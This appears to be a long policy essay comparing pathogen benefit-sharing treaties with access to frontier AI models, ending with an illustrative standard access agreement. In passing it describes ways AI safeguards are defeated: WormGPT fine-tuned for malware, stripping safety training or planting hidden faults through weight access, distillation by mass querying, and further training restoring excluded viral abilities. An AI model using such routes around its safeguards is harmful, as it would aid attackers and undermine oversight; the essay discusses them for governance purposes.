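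"Enough countries" has to include the large markets. If the countries enforcing the rule accounted for only 5% of a company's sales, leaving those markets would probably be cheaper than handing over a fifth of production on poor terms. Love himself says that some of the opposition comes from countries that don't want to enforce the set-aside or don't expect others to.

Timing is also a problem. Love limits the duty to products against the particular pathogen, so for a new disease, governments first have leverage when a company asks to sell its vaccine, and by then people are already dying. A health minister who refused a working vaccine over a missing contract would soon lose office. But the company would be losing sales every day, so the two sides might settle fast. Requiring the contract before clinical trials would be safer.

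### The same arrangement for AI models

Federated pathogen data and hosted access to AI models have the same basic structure. The user sends a request, the host runs it, and only the output leaves. The terms of access are quite different.

| | Federated pathogen data, as proposed | Hosted frontier models, as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | The provider country, or a host it picks | The developer and its cloud partners |
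| Logging | Every query, tied to the user and the sequence | Prompts and answers, for 30 days in the case of Anthropic's Mythos-class models |
| Withdrawal | Graduated penalties under rules that all parties set | The developer's decision, or its government's |
| Outside research | Users send their own programs to work on the raw data | Users mostly send prompts and can't examine the weights |
| Dependence on the host | Companies and scientists depend on the provider's node | Customers depend on the developer and its government |

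Custody protects a model far better than it protects a virus because a model's weights are much larger than a virus's genome. A node that limited each user to 10 megabytes of results a day could still leak more than 700 flu genomes daily, and one well-chosen result can reveal a virus completely. At the same limit, a thief would need about 270 years to extract a terabyte of model weights. Collecting a model's answers can produce only an imitation, and the campaign that Anthropic described took 16 million exchanges.

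In both systems, logging exposes honest users' work. A drug company that ran its analysis on a foreign government's computers would reveal what it was working on and perhaps how. A federated node could let users keep the logs themselves, as Anthropic now lets its business customers do, with an outside auditor able to open them after a suspected breach.

Withdrawing access is an effective penalty for anyone who will need the host again, but a suspended vaccine maker keeps the design it already has, and a suspended AI customer keeps the software the model wrote. The African proposal gives users more protection than AI companies do, because its penalties rise in steps and disputes can go to arbitration. Anthropic, for example, can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Nothing technical stops an AI developer from offering warnings, reasons and an independent appeal while keeping its model weights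 private.

AI developers can learn most from the federated design about how to support outside research. Under that design, a scientist could run her own program at the node on the actual sequences. A researcher who uses a frontier model through a chat window can study only its behaviour. To find out why the model gave a dangerous answer, she may need to look at the numbers inside it, or retrain it and see what changes. The developer could run her program for this on its own machines and check the output. The size limit fails to protect a virus, but it would work well for a model because the weights are enormous and a chart of what happened inside the model is small. The researcher would still have to trust the developer to run her program on the real model, and the developer would see her methods before she published.

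Both arrangements leave users dependent on a host that can cut them off. The US directive of June 2026 cut off users of two Anthropic models within hours. A provider country could do the same to vaccine companies by shutting its node. Indonesia cut off access more slowly in 2006, when it stopped sending flu samples. Certification and common rules might discourage this, but a certification board can't restart a server in another country. Users who had already downloaded the data could keep working, which is the best argument for allowing downloads.

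### Custodians and customers

Poorer states are custodians of the resource in the pathogen talks but users in the AI market. The Africa Group writes of its sequences, "Access is granted, the resource is not," and an AI company could say the same of its models in its terms of service. European negotiators want pathogen data to circulate freely, while Europe's cybersecurity agency has to apply to an American company to use Mythos.

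Neither side is necessarily inconsistent. African governments want custody because they have shared before and received little in return. Caribbean states said at the talks that small islands had shared pathogens and sequences promptly during the COVID-19 pandemic, then were among the last to get vaccines. AI developers want custody to protect their revenue and to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers. But unlike AI developers, who already have custody and wrote their own duties, the Africa Group proposes custody with duties that it can't change alone: a common rulebook, the same access at every host, and outside certification.

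The two kinds of custody can also conflict. A Ugandan laboratory might want a frontier model to search the sequences in its national node for signs of a new outbreak. If the sequences aren't allowed to leave the node and the weights aren't allowed to leave the developer's computers, the analysis can't happen unless one of them moves. A cloud company trusted by both sides could hold both, though Uganda's data might then sit on American computers under American law. The laboratory could instead run an open-weight model locally and accept whatever capabilities it lacks compared with frontier models.

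## What would each side give and receive if the resource were an AI model?

A country that can run an open-weight model on its own computers has less reason to accept a developer's terms. How much that weakens a bargain over frontier AI depends on what the two sides are trading, and writers on the subject describe at least three different trades.

| What counts as the resource | Who supplies it | What the supplier receives | What the other side receives |
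|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | People, communities and countries | Money, or access to the finished model | Data it may lawfully train on |
| The model | The developer | Fees, information, compliance with its conditions | Use of the model |
| Access to AI as a matter of foreign policy | States that host frontier developers and chip makers | Commitments on safety and on the spread of dangerous systems | Models, computing power, training or cash |

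The main proposals for sharing AI's benefits borrow little from the ABS treaties. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain, is the fullest survey of the options. It covers sharing the inputs to AI (such as computing power and data), access to finished systems, or the money AI earns. Its precedents come mostly from nuclear energy, vaccine finance and climate policy. A recipient need not have supplied anything, so much of what it describes is closer to foreign aid than to ABS.

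Belfield connects the Nagoya Protocol to AI in a footnote to his paper on four institutions for frontier AI. He mentions the moral case for sharing with everyone, then remarks that many international agreements look more like "deals". As he reads it, the protocol gave poorer countries a share of benefits in exchange for their genetic resources. He doesn't say what bargaining power those countries would have over AI. Experience with seeds and viruses suggests that it would depend on whether they could refuse to supply something and whether the other side would miss it.

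### Paying for the training data

Belfield's footnote also compares genetic resources with the "data commons" that developers train their models on. If the comparison holds, a developer owes something to the people whose writing, speech and images it used.

Suppose a Ghanaian newspaper asks a developer to pay for its archive. If the developer copied the articles three years ago, the newspaper can't remove them from the model. It can block the developer's software from its website or go to court. But some of the largest known training sets contain more than 15 trillion tokens, which Dennis and colleagues equate to about 128 million books. A model trained without one newspaper would work just as well, so the developer loses almost nothing if the newspaper refuses access.

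Genetic sequences have the same weakness once they are public. *“Just” Sharing* (Bagley 2022) describes companies using and patenting vast amounts of sequence data without permission from the countries the samples came from. Thomas gives a newer example, Evo 2, a DNA model trained on 9.3 trillion genetic letters from more than 100,000 species. He sees no attempt by its makers to pay or consult the communities that looked after those species.

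Refusing to share data is more effective when the data aren't public yet. A hospital network with millions of unpublished scans has something to sell, and so does a community whose language hardly appears online. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes this case for Japan, because outsiders can't easily reproduce its factories' records of how machines behave in production. Competing firms could train a shared model on those records without the raw data leaving each plant, much as African governments want to keep pathogen sequences on their own computers. Indonesia had similar leverage with flu viruses because vaccine makers always needed the next sample.

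Suppliers could also refuse together, which a developer would find harder to ignore than a refusal from one newspaper. Dennis and colleagues describe a proposal for public data trusts, which would license data to developers and receive a percentage of the revenue from the resulting models. Such a trust would be a multilateral system for data. It would also have the drawback Thomas sees in any pool, that individual suppliers lose the power to refuse.

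The individual payments would be small. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue paid 1% of it for data and divided the money equally among the equivalent of 128 million books, each book would earn about 78 cents a year. Few authors would feel that they had been paid, but the total of $100 million a year might still finance a useful fund for libraries or schools.

The Cali Fund tests whether AI companies will pay for data voluntarily, at least for genetic data. Thomas cites a rough calculation that six large technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, should together have paid between $1.5 billion and $3.74 billion based on their 2024 results. None of them paid. The companies could argue that this is too much, since the fund's rates apply to a company's whole business, most of which may have nothing to do with genes. They haven't needed to argue this because a company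 that doesn't pay faces no consequences.

One way to get a commitment is to ask before much money is at stake. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, possibly set at a noticeable fraction of world economic output. The promise costs little for a company that doubts it will ever reach that threshold. The flu set-aside is similar in this respect, and the Windfall Clause would need the same care over escape clauses. OpenAI's original structure capped investors' returns in a similar spirit, but by early 2025 the company was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to attract investment. According to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI, which would face the same question of who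 has to contribute.

### Accepting conditions for the model

If the resource is an AI model, the developer can refuse access to anyone. A user can also reject the developer's conditions, but losing one clinic in Malawi would make little difference to a company with millions of customers.

Users already pay for what they get. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues calculated that a month's moderate use of a leading model, a million tokens in and a million out, would cost $18. That was about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen a lot since then, but the newest models are still expensive. The same amount of use would cost $48 on Mythos 5.2 at its November 2026 price, close to half of Ethiopia's monthly GDP per person. Adding a royalty would increase the cost most, relative to income, for the poorest users.

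Under a fairer contract, the clinic in Malawi would provide information instead of money. It could record where the model misunderstands Chichewa or recommends a drug that no local pharmacy stocks. The developer would have trouble getting this information any other way, and could use it to improve the product for the clinic. The developer, as holder of the resource, would then be receiving a non-monetary benefit, which is unusual in ABS, though this would give the clinic little leverage.

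Dennis and colleagues also consider lower prices in poorer countries, which streaming and software companies already offer because doing so earns them more. AI developers might do the same, but customers in richer countries could disguise their location to get the discount. Governments could subsidise access instead, as donors do with vaccines. Neither approach would help the third of the world's population without reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023.

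Some conditions could leave users worse off in the long run. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a climate scheme meant to move green technology to poorer countries, many transfers came with intellectual property clauses that made the technology hard to adapt. An AI contract could do similar damage by forbidding a country's companies from building competing models, or by tying them to one cloud provider. Users also avoid burdensome terms when they can get the same material elsewhere. Plant breeders ordered their sorghum from the genebank that didn't require them to sign the seed contract.

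Buyers might do better through an intermediary. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, in which member states would pool money to acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people underserved by the market. A developer would find it harder to ignore a buyer acting for 80 countries than to ignore a single clinic. The Collaborative would still need a developer willing to sell, or enough money to train its own model. The paper also suggests offering membership only to countries that regulate AI responsibly or restrict its military use, which would make access a diplomatic tool.

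### Promising safety in exchange for access

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, sets out the diplomatic bargain most clearly. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems, and work together to keep dangerous ones from non-members. Benefit sharing would compensate countries for the other two commitments. They could choose benefits such as subsidised use of models, help with adapting them, reserved computing capacity and cash. Adan and colleagues combine much the same elements in their Oxford framework of December 2025: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

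Some countries have much more leverage than others when they refuse to join. If Kenya stays out, the members lose little, because no one is about to train a frontier model there. A rich Gulf state with cheap energy could cause more trouble by becoming what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a place where companies train models without safeguards. The members therefore have more reason to be generous to countries that could undermine the agreement than to poor countries that couldn't. Belfield suggests that poor countries could still offer policing and regulation, which would have some value to everyone else because AI misuse on their territory may threaten rich countries, as a laboratory accident would.

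O'Keefe warns that a country given model weights and computers could leave the agreement and keep both. He wants benefits that make recipients more capable without rewarding them for defecting, but he admits that nobody yet knows how to design them. Hosted access solves the defection problem for the supplier but makes the recipient dependent. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology with a country that is behind may encourage it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

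Both O'Keefe and Belfield rely on chips for enforcement. Belfield would let countries import large numbers of advanced AI chips only if they followed international safeguards. Chips work better for this than models because they are much harder to copy and each generation soon becomes outdated. A country that broke its promises would keep its old chips but fall behind, a bit like a vaccine maker cut off from new flu strains. But China is building its own chip industry, and its government could supply countries that don't like the American terms.

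Recipients have to trust the offer as well. Near the end of its term, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips and model weights. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but a week earlier Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal it. A government that had started rewriting its laws to qualify for a better group could have done so for nothing. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which plans around promised benefits may be more exposed when they disappear than if it had never had the promise.

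They also describe how such an exchange can become coercive. A leading state could restrict technology that companies would otherwise have sold abroad, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. The recipient would be making concessions to regain access it would have had anyway. It could also accept a good deal, let its hospitals or tax office become dependent on a foreign model, and face new demands ten years later.

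### What leading states offer in practice

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) think such exchanges will probably reinforce the power of the United States and China. They argue that past benefit sharing had mixed results and rarely reduced imbalances of power. As examples, they say that countries supplying genetic resources usually didn't get the resulting products, and that the UN's talk of outer space benefiting all humankind did little for countries without space programmes.

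The article is a short commentary and doesn't examine either case in detail, but the record of the ABS systems mostly supports its view on money and control. The record on access is less bleak. Most crop samples distributed by international genebanks went to Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Near East, and Malawian scientists received training in genomics. Poorer countries received useful things without gaining much say over the terms. An AI proposal could likewise provide useful aid without transferring power.

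*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a strategic argument addressed to the US government, supports sharing benefits to attract countries into a coalition on safe AI and to protect America's lead. It distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing but concedes that the line is fuzzy. A model that finds software flaws, for example, is a security product for an electricity company but may be a weapon for the government that regulates the company.

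The American offer so far looks more like export promotion than a safety bargain. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios gave details of the American AI Export Program. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the program's main elements are a scheme to combine other countries' leading AI firms with American technology, new financing through bodies such as the World Bank, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps. A country could gain a good deal from this, but what the United States seeks in return is mostly a larger market for its own companies.

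Governments may also have to choose between American and Chinese initiatives. By September 2026, 24 countries and blocs had signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, while China had launched a rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters and discussed by Brookings, said the American commitment was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with it. Reuters couldn't establish whether the letter would be sent. If Washington adopted this position, a country might lose access for joining a conflicting initiative, even if its safety record was perfect.

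Recent health agreements show how a powerful state can get the resource without promising much in return. The United States signed bilateral agreements with 14 African countries in late 2025. The medical charity MSF (2026) complains that these require countries to share pathogens and data but contain no concrete commitment to give them the resulting medical products. The agreements do fund health systems, so a government short of money may have good reason to sign. But each country negotiated alone, while in Geneva the African states were jointly asking for 20% of pandemic production.

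### How good is the free alternative?

A developer or government can get others to accept conditions only up to the value its contribution adds over the alternatives. Suppose a health ministry would save $10 million a year with a restricted model and $9.5 million with a free one, after paying for the computers. It would rationally accept conditions that cost it up to $500,000 a year. If the developer wants inspections, foreign storage of medical records and a ban on rival products, and these would cost the ministry more than that, it will take the free model.

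The free models are good, and many of the best are Chinese. In April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 models under a licence that allows almost any use. Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank, estimates that they cost about a seventh of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.7. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. Yadav thinks Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work, and Brookings calls the best of them "near-frontier".

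Developers seem to find Chinese models good enough for much of their work. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, Chinese models handled more than 45% of the weekly volume in spring 2026, up from under 2% in October 2024. This overstates their share of the world market, because big customers of American companies usually buy directly from those companies.

Whether eight months matters depends on the use. For translating health leaflets or sorting tax forms, last winter's best model is probably good enough. The delay matters more in cyber defence, because defenders are competing with attackers. If a free model finds 80 of the 100 serious flaws in a power company's software, an attacker with a better model needs to find only one of the other 20. Mythos Preview found flaws that had survived 27 years of expert testing in OpenBSD, an operating system known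 for its security.

Even there the advantage fades as other models catch up. If open models stay eight months behind, one would match the April version of Mythos around December 2026, at the early end of the 6 to 12 months in which Anthropic expected competitors to catch up. That date is only a rough guide, because the eight-month gap is an average across many tests and the gap in hacking may be wider. According to Anthropic, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws behind the June export order. A condition attached to any one model therefore loses its force within perhaps a year, and the developer keeps its leverage only by producing a better model that users want just as much.

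Open-weight models weaken the ordinary commercial bargain most. They have less effect on the safety bargain as O'Keefe and Belfield design it, because running such a model for a whole country still takes a lot of chips. Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it remains exposed to American export law. A small clinic can avoid this exposure by running a modest model on one machine, but a national health service can't.

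Using Chinese models also creates a dependence. Yadav points out that the developers keep the training data and methods secret, so a free licence doesn't rule out hidden bias or a backdoor. He expects American agencies to put pressure on countries that build on these models, as they did over Huawei's telephone equipment. A Chinese developer could also stop publishing its newest weights. Users would keep their existing copies, which no supplier can switch off, but these would slowly become outdated.

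### Who was left out of Glasswing

Complaints about Project Glasswing came from rich countries as well as poor ones. According to Yadav, Germany's central bank publicly called for European access to Mythos, and India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the central bank and the payments authority. In Singapore, the minister Tan Kiat How told parliament in May that the government had no direct access, and warned against assuming it would always get early access to frontier models. None of these governments could force an American company to give them access.

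In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, the Indonesian writer Tuhu Nugraha makes two complaints. Countries outside the first circle had less time and information to prepare for risks that would reach them too, and they had no say in which risks mattered or how much risk was acceptable. The June expansion to organisations in more than 15 countries partly addressed the first complaint but not the second, because Anthropic and the US government still chose the members.

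Security is a serious reason to choose recipients, since each extra user of a hacking tool adds another chance of a stolen password or a dishonest employee. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned that uncontrolled access to models like Mythos would be a systemic risk. Dennis and colleagues add that poorer countries may suffer most from misuse because they have less money to recover from an attack. On this view, a Kenyan hospital is better off if Mythos goes to 50 careful organisations than if it goes to everyone, including the hospital.

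That argument justifies checking users, but not every criterion that Anthropic used. Counting how many people an attack could affect, as Anthropic did in June, favours large countries and global software firms. If it had asked what share of a country's population an attack could affect, the only electricity company in a small country would have ranked near the top. The security risk of admitting that company would have been the same under either measure.

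Much of what Nugraha asks for doesn't require access to the model. He wants early warning, limited testing partnerships and joint exercises for banks, power grids and public administration. Without giving a national cybersecurity agency access to the model, a developer could warn it that a certain type of attack was about to become much easier and give it three months to prepare. The developer would have to trust the agency not to leak the warning to attackers, but software companies already take that risk when they notify customers of a flaw before publishing it.

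### Ways to gain leverage

In the longer term, Nugraha proposes a Digital Non-Aligned Movement, named after the countries that avoided joining either side in the Cold War. Its members would share information and bargain together over access. Wiaterek and Snoeij focus on India, which they describe as the largest open market for technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market. India could ask for model access and help with its own AI industry as a condition of doing business there. Like James Love's plan for vaccines, this works only for countries whose market is too valuable for a company to lose.

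Yadav would rather governments keep the ability to change supplier, for instance by writing software that can run on more than one company's model. Brookings recommends something similar for Europe, Japan and South Korea, with open-weight models as a fallback when a supplier or its government cuts off access. These countries also make equipment and memory chips that American companies need. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these, since that would invite retaliation, but considers the mutual dependence a reason for restraint on both sides.

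Open models may be the cheapest way for poorer countries to reduce their dependence on frontier developers. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, which came out of a workshop convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes an AI Public Infrastructure Initiative that would provide datasets, models and programming interfaces as shared public resources, with India's public payment system as its example. A group of countries could maintain one open model for their main languages and add to it each year. They would still want a frontier model for some work, but being able to refuse a bad contract would help them negotiate better terms.

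The insurance depends on developers continuing to publish strong weights, some of which may eventually be too dangerous for anyone to publish. Governments that ask poorer countries to support limits on open models would be asking them to give up their main source of leverage. Those governments would have to offer something dependable in return, and after Glasswing and the June directive, a promise of hosted access may not be enough.

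### Who votes on the rules

The ABS treaties give poor countries more formal power than any current arrangement for AI. Each party to the Convention on Biological Diversity has one vote, but the parties have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so they decide by consensus. The Plant Treaty also gives each party one vote and normally requires consensus, so a country with two million people can hold up a seed contract that the United States supports. Each member state of the World Health Assembly has one vote, and a two-thirds majority can adopt a treaty, although governments usually try to avoid voting.

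Indigenous peoples can speak at the biodiversity talks, but neither they nor companies can vote. Having a vote doesn't bring in money, as the Cali Fund shows. Under consensus, countries can block changes they dislike but can't make others accept changes they want.

AI has nothing comparable. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries, with about 9% of the world's population, belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. Dennis and colleagues suggest treating a share in decisions as a benefit in itself. O'Keefe says recipient countries should be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share, though in his plan the United States and its allies would still control the chips.

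Belfield considers several voting systems for a joint AI project led by the United States. Countries could decide by consensus, have one vote each, or have votes partly in proportion to what they pay, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects none of these, because Washington would fear deadlock or being outvoted. More likely, the US government would make the decisions and consult its partners, who could leave if they were unhappy. The right to leave would give some protection to the Netherlands, because the chip industry needs its machines, but very little to Malawi.

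*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead uses climate policy as its model, where all countries take part but richer ones accept heavier duties. It would combine equal participation with controlled flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries. Equal participation would probably mean deciding by consensus. When seed talks fail, the 2006 contract stays in force and genebanks keep sending samples to everyone who accepts it, but if AI talks failed, developers and their governments would continue to decide who gets access.

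## What would a standard access agreement for a frontier model say?

A developer and its users could sign a standard contract long before governments agree on who votes. The agreement below is an illustration that nobody has proposed or adopted, and its figures are starting points for debate. It follows the structure of the seed contract and draws on three recent frameworks for controlling access and the licences for open-weight models to fill the gaps. The developer is the Provider, and whoever works with the model is the User. An independent Board, which governments would have to create, does what FAO does for seeds.

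### Three frameworks to build on

Carter and Butchello consider the danger of a biological AI tool together with the form of access to it. They use "full model" to mean the code, data and weights together.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it as a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
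| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

A level 1 tool might predict whether two proteins will bind. A level 4 tool might have been trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and on new laboratory results about what their variants do. A developer that keeps a tool hosted can generally apply the checks for one level lower.

The developer confirms that a user is identifiable and legitimate by checking an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution. Users who must give a reason for access also show an identity document or join a video call, and provide evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer checks grant documents or contacts someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

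*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, covers access for outside experts who test closed models. It uses three levels of access. Black-box testers can only ask questions and read answers. Grey-box testers see some of the model's internal workings and may be able to train it further. White-box testers get everything, including the weights and training data. Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of each kind of access. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because a tester could strip out the safety training or plant a hidden fault. The ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative.

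*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts newly created biological data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data that could teach a model how to make a potential pandemic virus spread faster, cause worse disease or evade immunity. In between, the controls build up from managed access and audit logs to identity checks and approval of each use. For the top two levels, researchers would send their programs to a secure computing environment and could take out only results that had been checked. If they trained a model there on high-hazard data, they couldn't remove its weights.

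### What open-weight licences achieve

The MIT licence, an old standard for software, lets people use, change and pass on the material as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. A developer that releases a model under it has no contractual grounds to object if somebody uses the model to write malware.

Other licences, such as Meta's for Llama 4, add a list of forbidden uses. Meta's licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Anyone who distributes the model must attach the licence. Meta can end the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete the model. The OpenRAIL licences, a family written for AI models, require users to pass the list of forbidden uses on to anyone who receives the model or a derived model.

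There is little evidence that these lists restrain people who want to do harm. Özcan and colleagues conclude from the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. A licence is also unlikely to deter someone who sells tools to criminals. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, which appeared in 2023 as a tool for writing malware and phishing messages. Its creator built it on the open model GPT-J and claimed to have trained it further on malware data.

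No court seems to have enforced a use restriction on open weights. Many companies probably comply with these restrictions, because their lawyers read licences before their engineers build on a model, but there is no public record of their compliance.

### What the user gets

> Clause 1 (supply). The Provider supplies the model version named in the annex, through hosted use, hosted further training or a copy of the weights. It chooses the most contained form that lets the User do the agreed work. It gives 90 days' notice before withdrawing a hosted version.

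The annex comes from the seed contract, which lists every sample with the information the genebank holds on it. The User also needs notice of changes, because a developer can replace a hosted model overnight, while a wheat sample doesn't change after delivery. The three forms roughly match the three levels of access that Hurel and colleagues use, except that a copy of the weights needn't include the training data.

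In hosted further training, the User's data changes a copy of the model that stays on the Provider's computers. This can give the model abilities that the developer deliberately left out. The makers of the DNA model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life from its training data, and it did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues report that some of them trained the model further on human viruses, and that it got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. The Provider should therefore screen the data that Users upload as well as the questions they ask.

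> Clause 2 (eligibility). Anyone who passes the checks for a tier gets access on that tier's terms. The Provider decides within 15 working days and gives written reasons for a refusal. It may not refuse a User for being small, new or based in a poor country.

Genebanks accept almost anyone who agrees to the seed contract. That would be reckless for a model that can break into power stations, so the draft adds Carter and Butchello's checks. The two warn that such checks often favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person, rather than an automated system, to judge applications. The draft should also accept several kinds of proof, so that a clinic could show its operating licence where a university would show publications.

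The deadline follows Bloomfield and colleagues, who note that committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide. Export law would still override the clause, so an American developer couldn't supply a User whom the US government had barred.

> Clause 3 (permitted use). A User with hosted access may do any lawful work not on the list of prohibited uses. A User who holds the weights may do only the work described in the annex.

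The seed contract permits only the uses it lists, while open-weight licences permit any use they don't prohibit. A list of prohibitions is reasonable for hosted use, because the Provider can notice a new kind of abuse and add it to the list. Once the weights are on somebody else's computer, the Provider can't see how they are used, so the seed contract's narrower rule is safer.

### Copies and descendants

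> Clause 4 (onward transfer). The User may publish the model's answers, except material the annex marks as dangerous. The User may not share its login or pass on the weights. Anyone else who wants access must apply to the Provider. The User is responsible for any leak its carelessness causes.

This reverses the seed rule, which lets a breeder pass a sample on under a new contract. Carter and Butchello would allow similar transfers of level 2 tools if each new recipient is identifiable and legitimate. At levels 3 and 4 they would forbid passing the tool on, and they suggest asking for a signature because people click through terms without reading them.

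An access agreement should restrict a model's answers less than its weights. KEI (2025) reproduces, in a collection of contract clauses, the licence that the International HapMap Project used in 2003 for its database of human genetic variation. Researchers could disclose the data only to people who had confirmed in writing that they held the same licence, so they couldn't publish individual genotypes in a journal, where some readers wouldn't have signed. The project later dropped the registration requirement. A similar rule for a model's answers would stop a hospital from showing a software company a flaw it had found using the model.

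> Clause 5 (derived models). A derived model is one that the User makes by training the supplied model further, or by training another model on more than 100,000 of the supplied model's answers. The User owns the derived model. For three years it stays in the supplied model's tier, unless an independent tester finds that it belongs in a lower one.

The seed negotiators tried to settle when the contract would stop covering a sample's descendants. Their text appears in the European Commission's *Draft Revised Standard Material Transfer Agreement* (2025), part of the EU's position for the Lima talks, but governments didn't adopt it there. Under it, a breeder who shared a half-finished line would be free of the contract after 12 years. She would also be free if less than 12.5% of the line's pedigree came from the sample, unless the sample had supplied a commercially valuable trait. Three crosses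 with unrelated plants reduce the share to 12.5%, so a fourth would normally be enough. The cut-off for payment on finished varieties was 6.25%.

Percentages make little sense for models, because a user can remove most of a model's safety training by changing a tiny fraction of its weights, and a model trained only on another model's answers contains none of that model's weights. The seed draft's exception for valuable traits is more useful because it depends on what the descendant can do. In the AI version, an independent tester checks whether the descendant still has the dangerous ability. Twelve years would be far too long when free models are about eight months behind the best ones.

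OpenRAIL licences already count a model trained on another model's answers as derived. The threshold of 100,000 is arbitrary, but it would cover a copying campaign like the one Anthropic reported, which involved 16 million exchanges, and exclude a student who trains a small model on a few thousand answers. Enforcement still depends on the Provider noticing the copying.

The contracts in the KEI collection differ widely on ownership. The American biotechnology industry's model agreement bars patents on a sample as received but allows them on inventions developed from it. A plant-breeding agreement forbids patents on anything the recipient couldn't have made without the material, unless the supplier agrees. The draft takes the first approach, because a hospital that has spent a year adapting a model to its own records shouldn't need the developer's permission to keep the result.

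### Records and incidents

> Clause 6 (logs and privacy). The Provider records who used the model, when and how much. The User stores its own prompts and the model's answers for 30 days in a form that nobody can alter. The Provider may read them only after a listed warning sign appears, and must tell the User within 30 days of doing so.

The seed contract exempts genebanks from tracking individual samples, so it isn't a useful model here. WHO's flu network is a closer model because it records every shipment of virus. The 30-day period comes from Anthropic's rules for its Mythos-class models.

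A Provider can do quite a lot of monitoring without reading anyone's prompts. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden jump in downloads or a login from an unexpected country. For the most dangerous data, they would add facial recognition and behavioural checks that learn how each person types. The draft leaves these out because they collect months of intimate data that a Provider could misuse. Some scientists already hesitate to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said researchers feared their interests could make them a target for intimidation or funding cuts.

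> Clause 7 (incidents). A party that suspects a leak, a stolen login or an undisclosed dangerous ability tells the other party within 24 hours. Serious cases also go to the Board within 72 hours. The Provider may not punish a User for a fault that the User found and reported in good faith.

A company under the seed contract reports its sales once a year, but a stolen password needs to be reported much sooner. Most of this clause comes from Hurel and colleagues, who want evaluators to report breaches, and to disclose dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours, though they don't specify the number. They also recommend legal protection for good-faith research. Their proposals mostly concern evaluators' duties to developers. The draft makes the duty mutual, because a User may have built its defences around a model that the Provider now knows to be faulty.

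### What $10 billion in sales would yield

> Clause 8 (benefits). The Provider pays 0.1% of its yearly revenue into a fund that buys access for Users in poorer countries. If the Board declares an emergency, the Provider reserves for eligible Users 20% of the computing capacity it uses to run models, half free and half at cost, for up to 30 days a year. Users report the faults they find but owe no share of their earnings.

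Under this clause the Provider pays, whereas in most ABS contracts the user does. The clause combines the sequence fund's revenue rate with the set-aside planned for pandemic vaccines. Unlike the flu contract, it doesn't let the company choose from a list of options, because every company would probably choose the cheapest one.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in sales and $1 billion in profit. To estimate the cost of the set-aside, assume also that it spends $4 billion a year running its models and that customers use all the capacity.

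| Rule | Calculation | Yearly cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed rate, closed model | 1.1% of $10 billion, less 30% | $77 million |
| Seed rate, open model | Exempt | Nothing |
| Seed contract's flat rate | 0.5% of $10 billion | $50 million |
| Sequence fund, by revenue | 0.1% of $10 billion | $10 million |
| Sequence fund, by profit | 1% of $1 billion | $10 million |
| 20% set-aside, all year | $2 billion in lost sales, less $400 million from capacity sold at cost | $1.6 billion |
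| 20% set-aside, 30 days | $1.6 billion × 30/365 | About $130 million |

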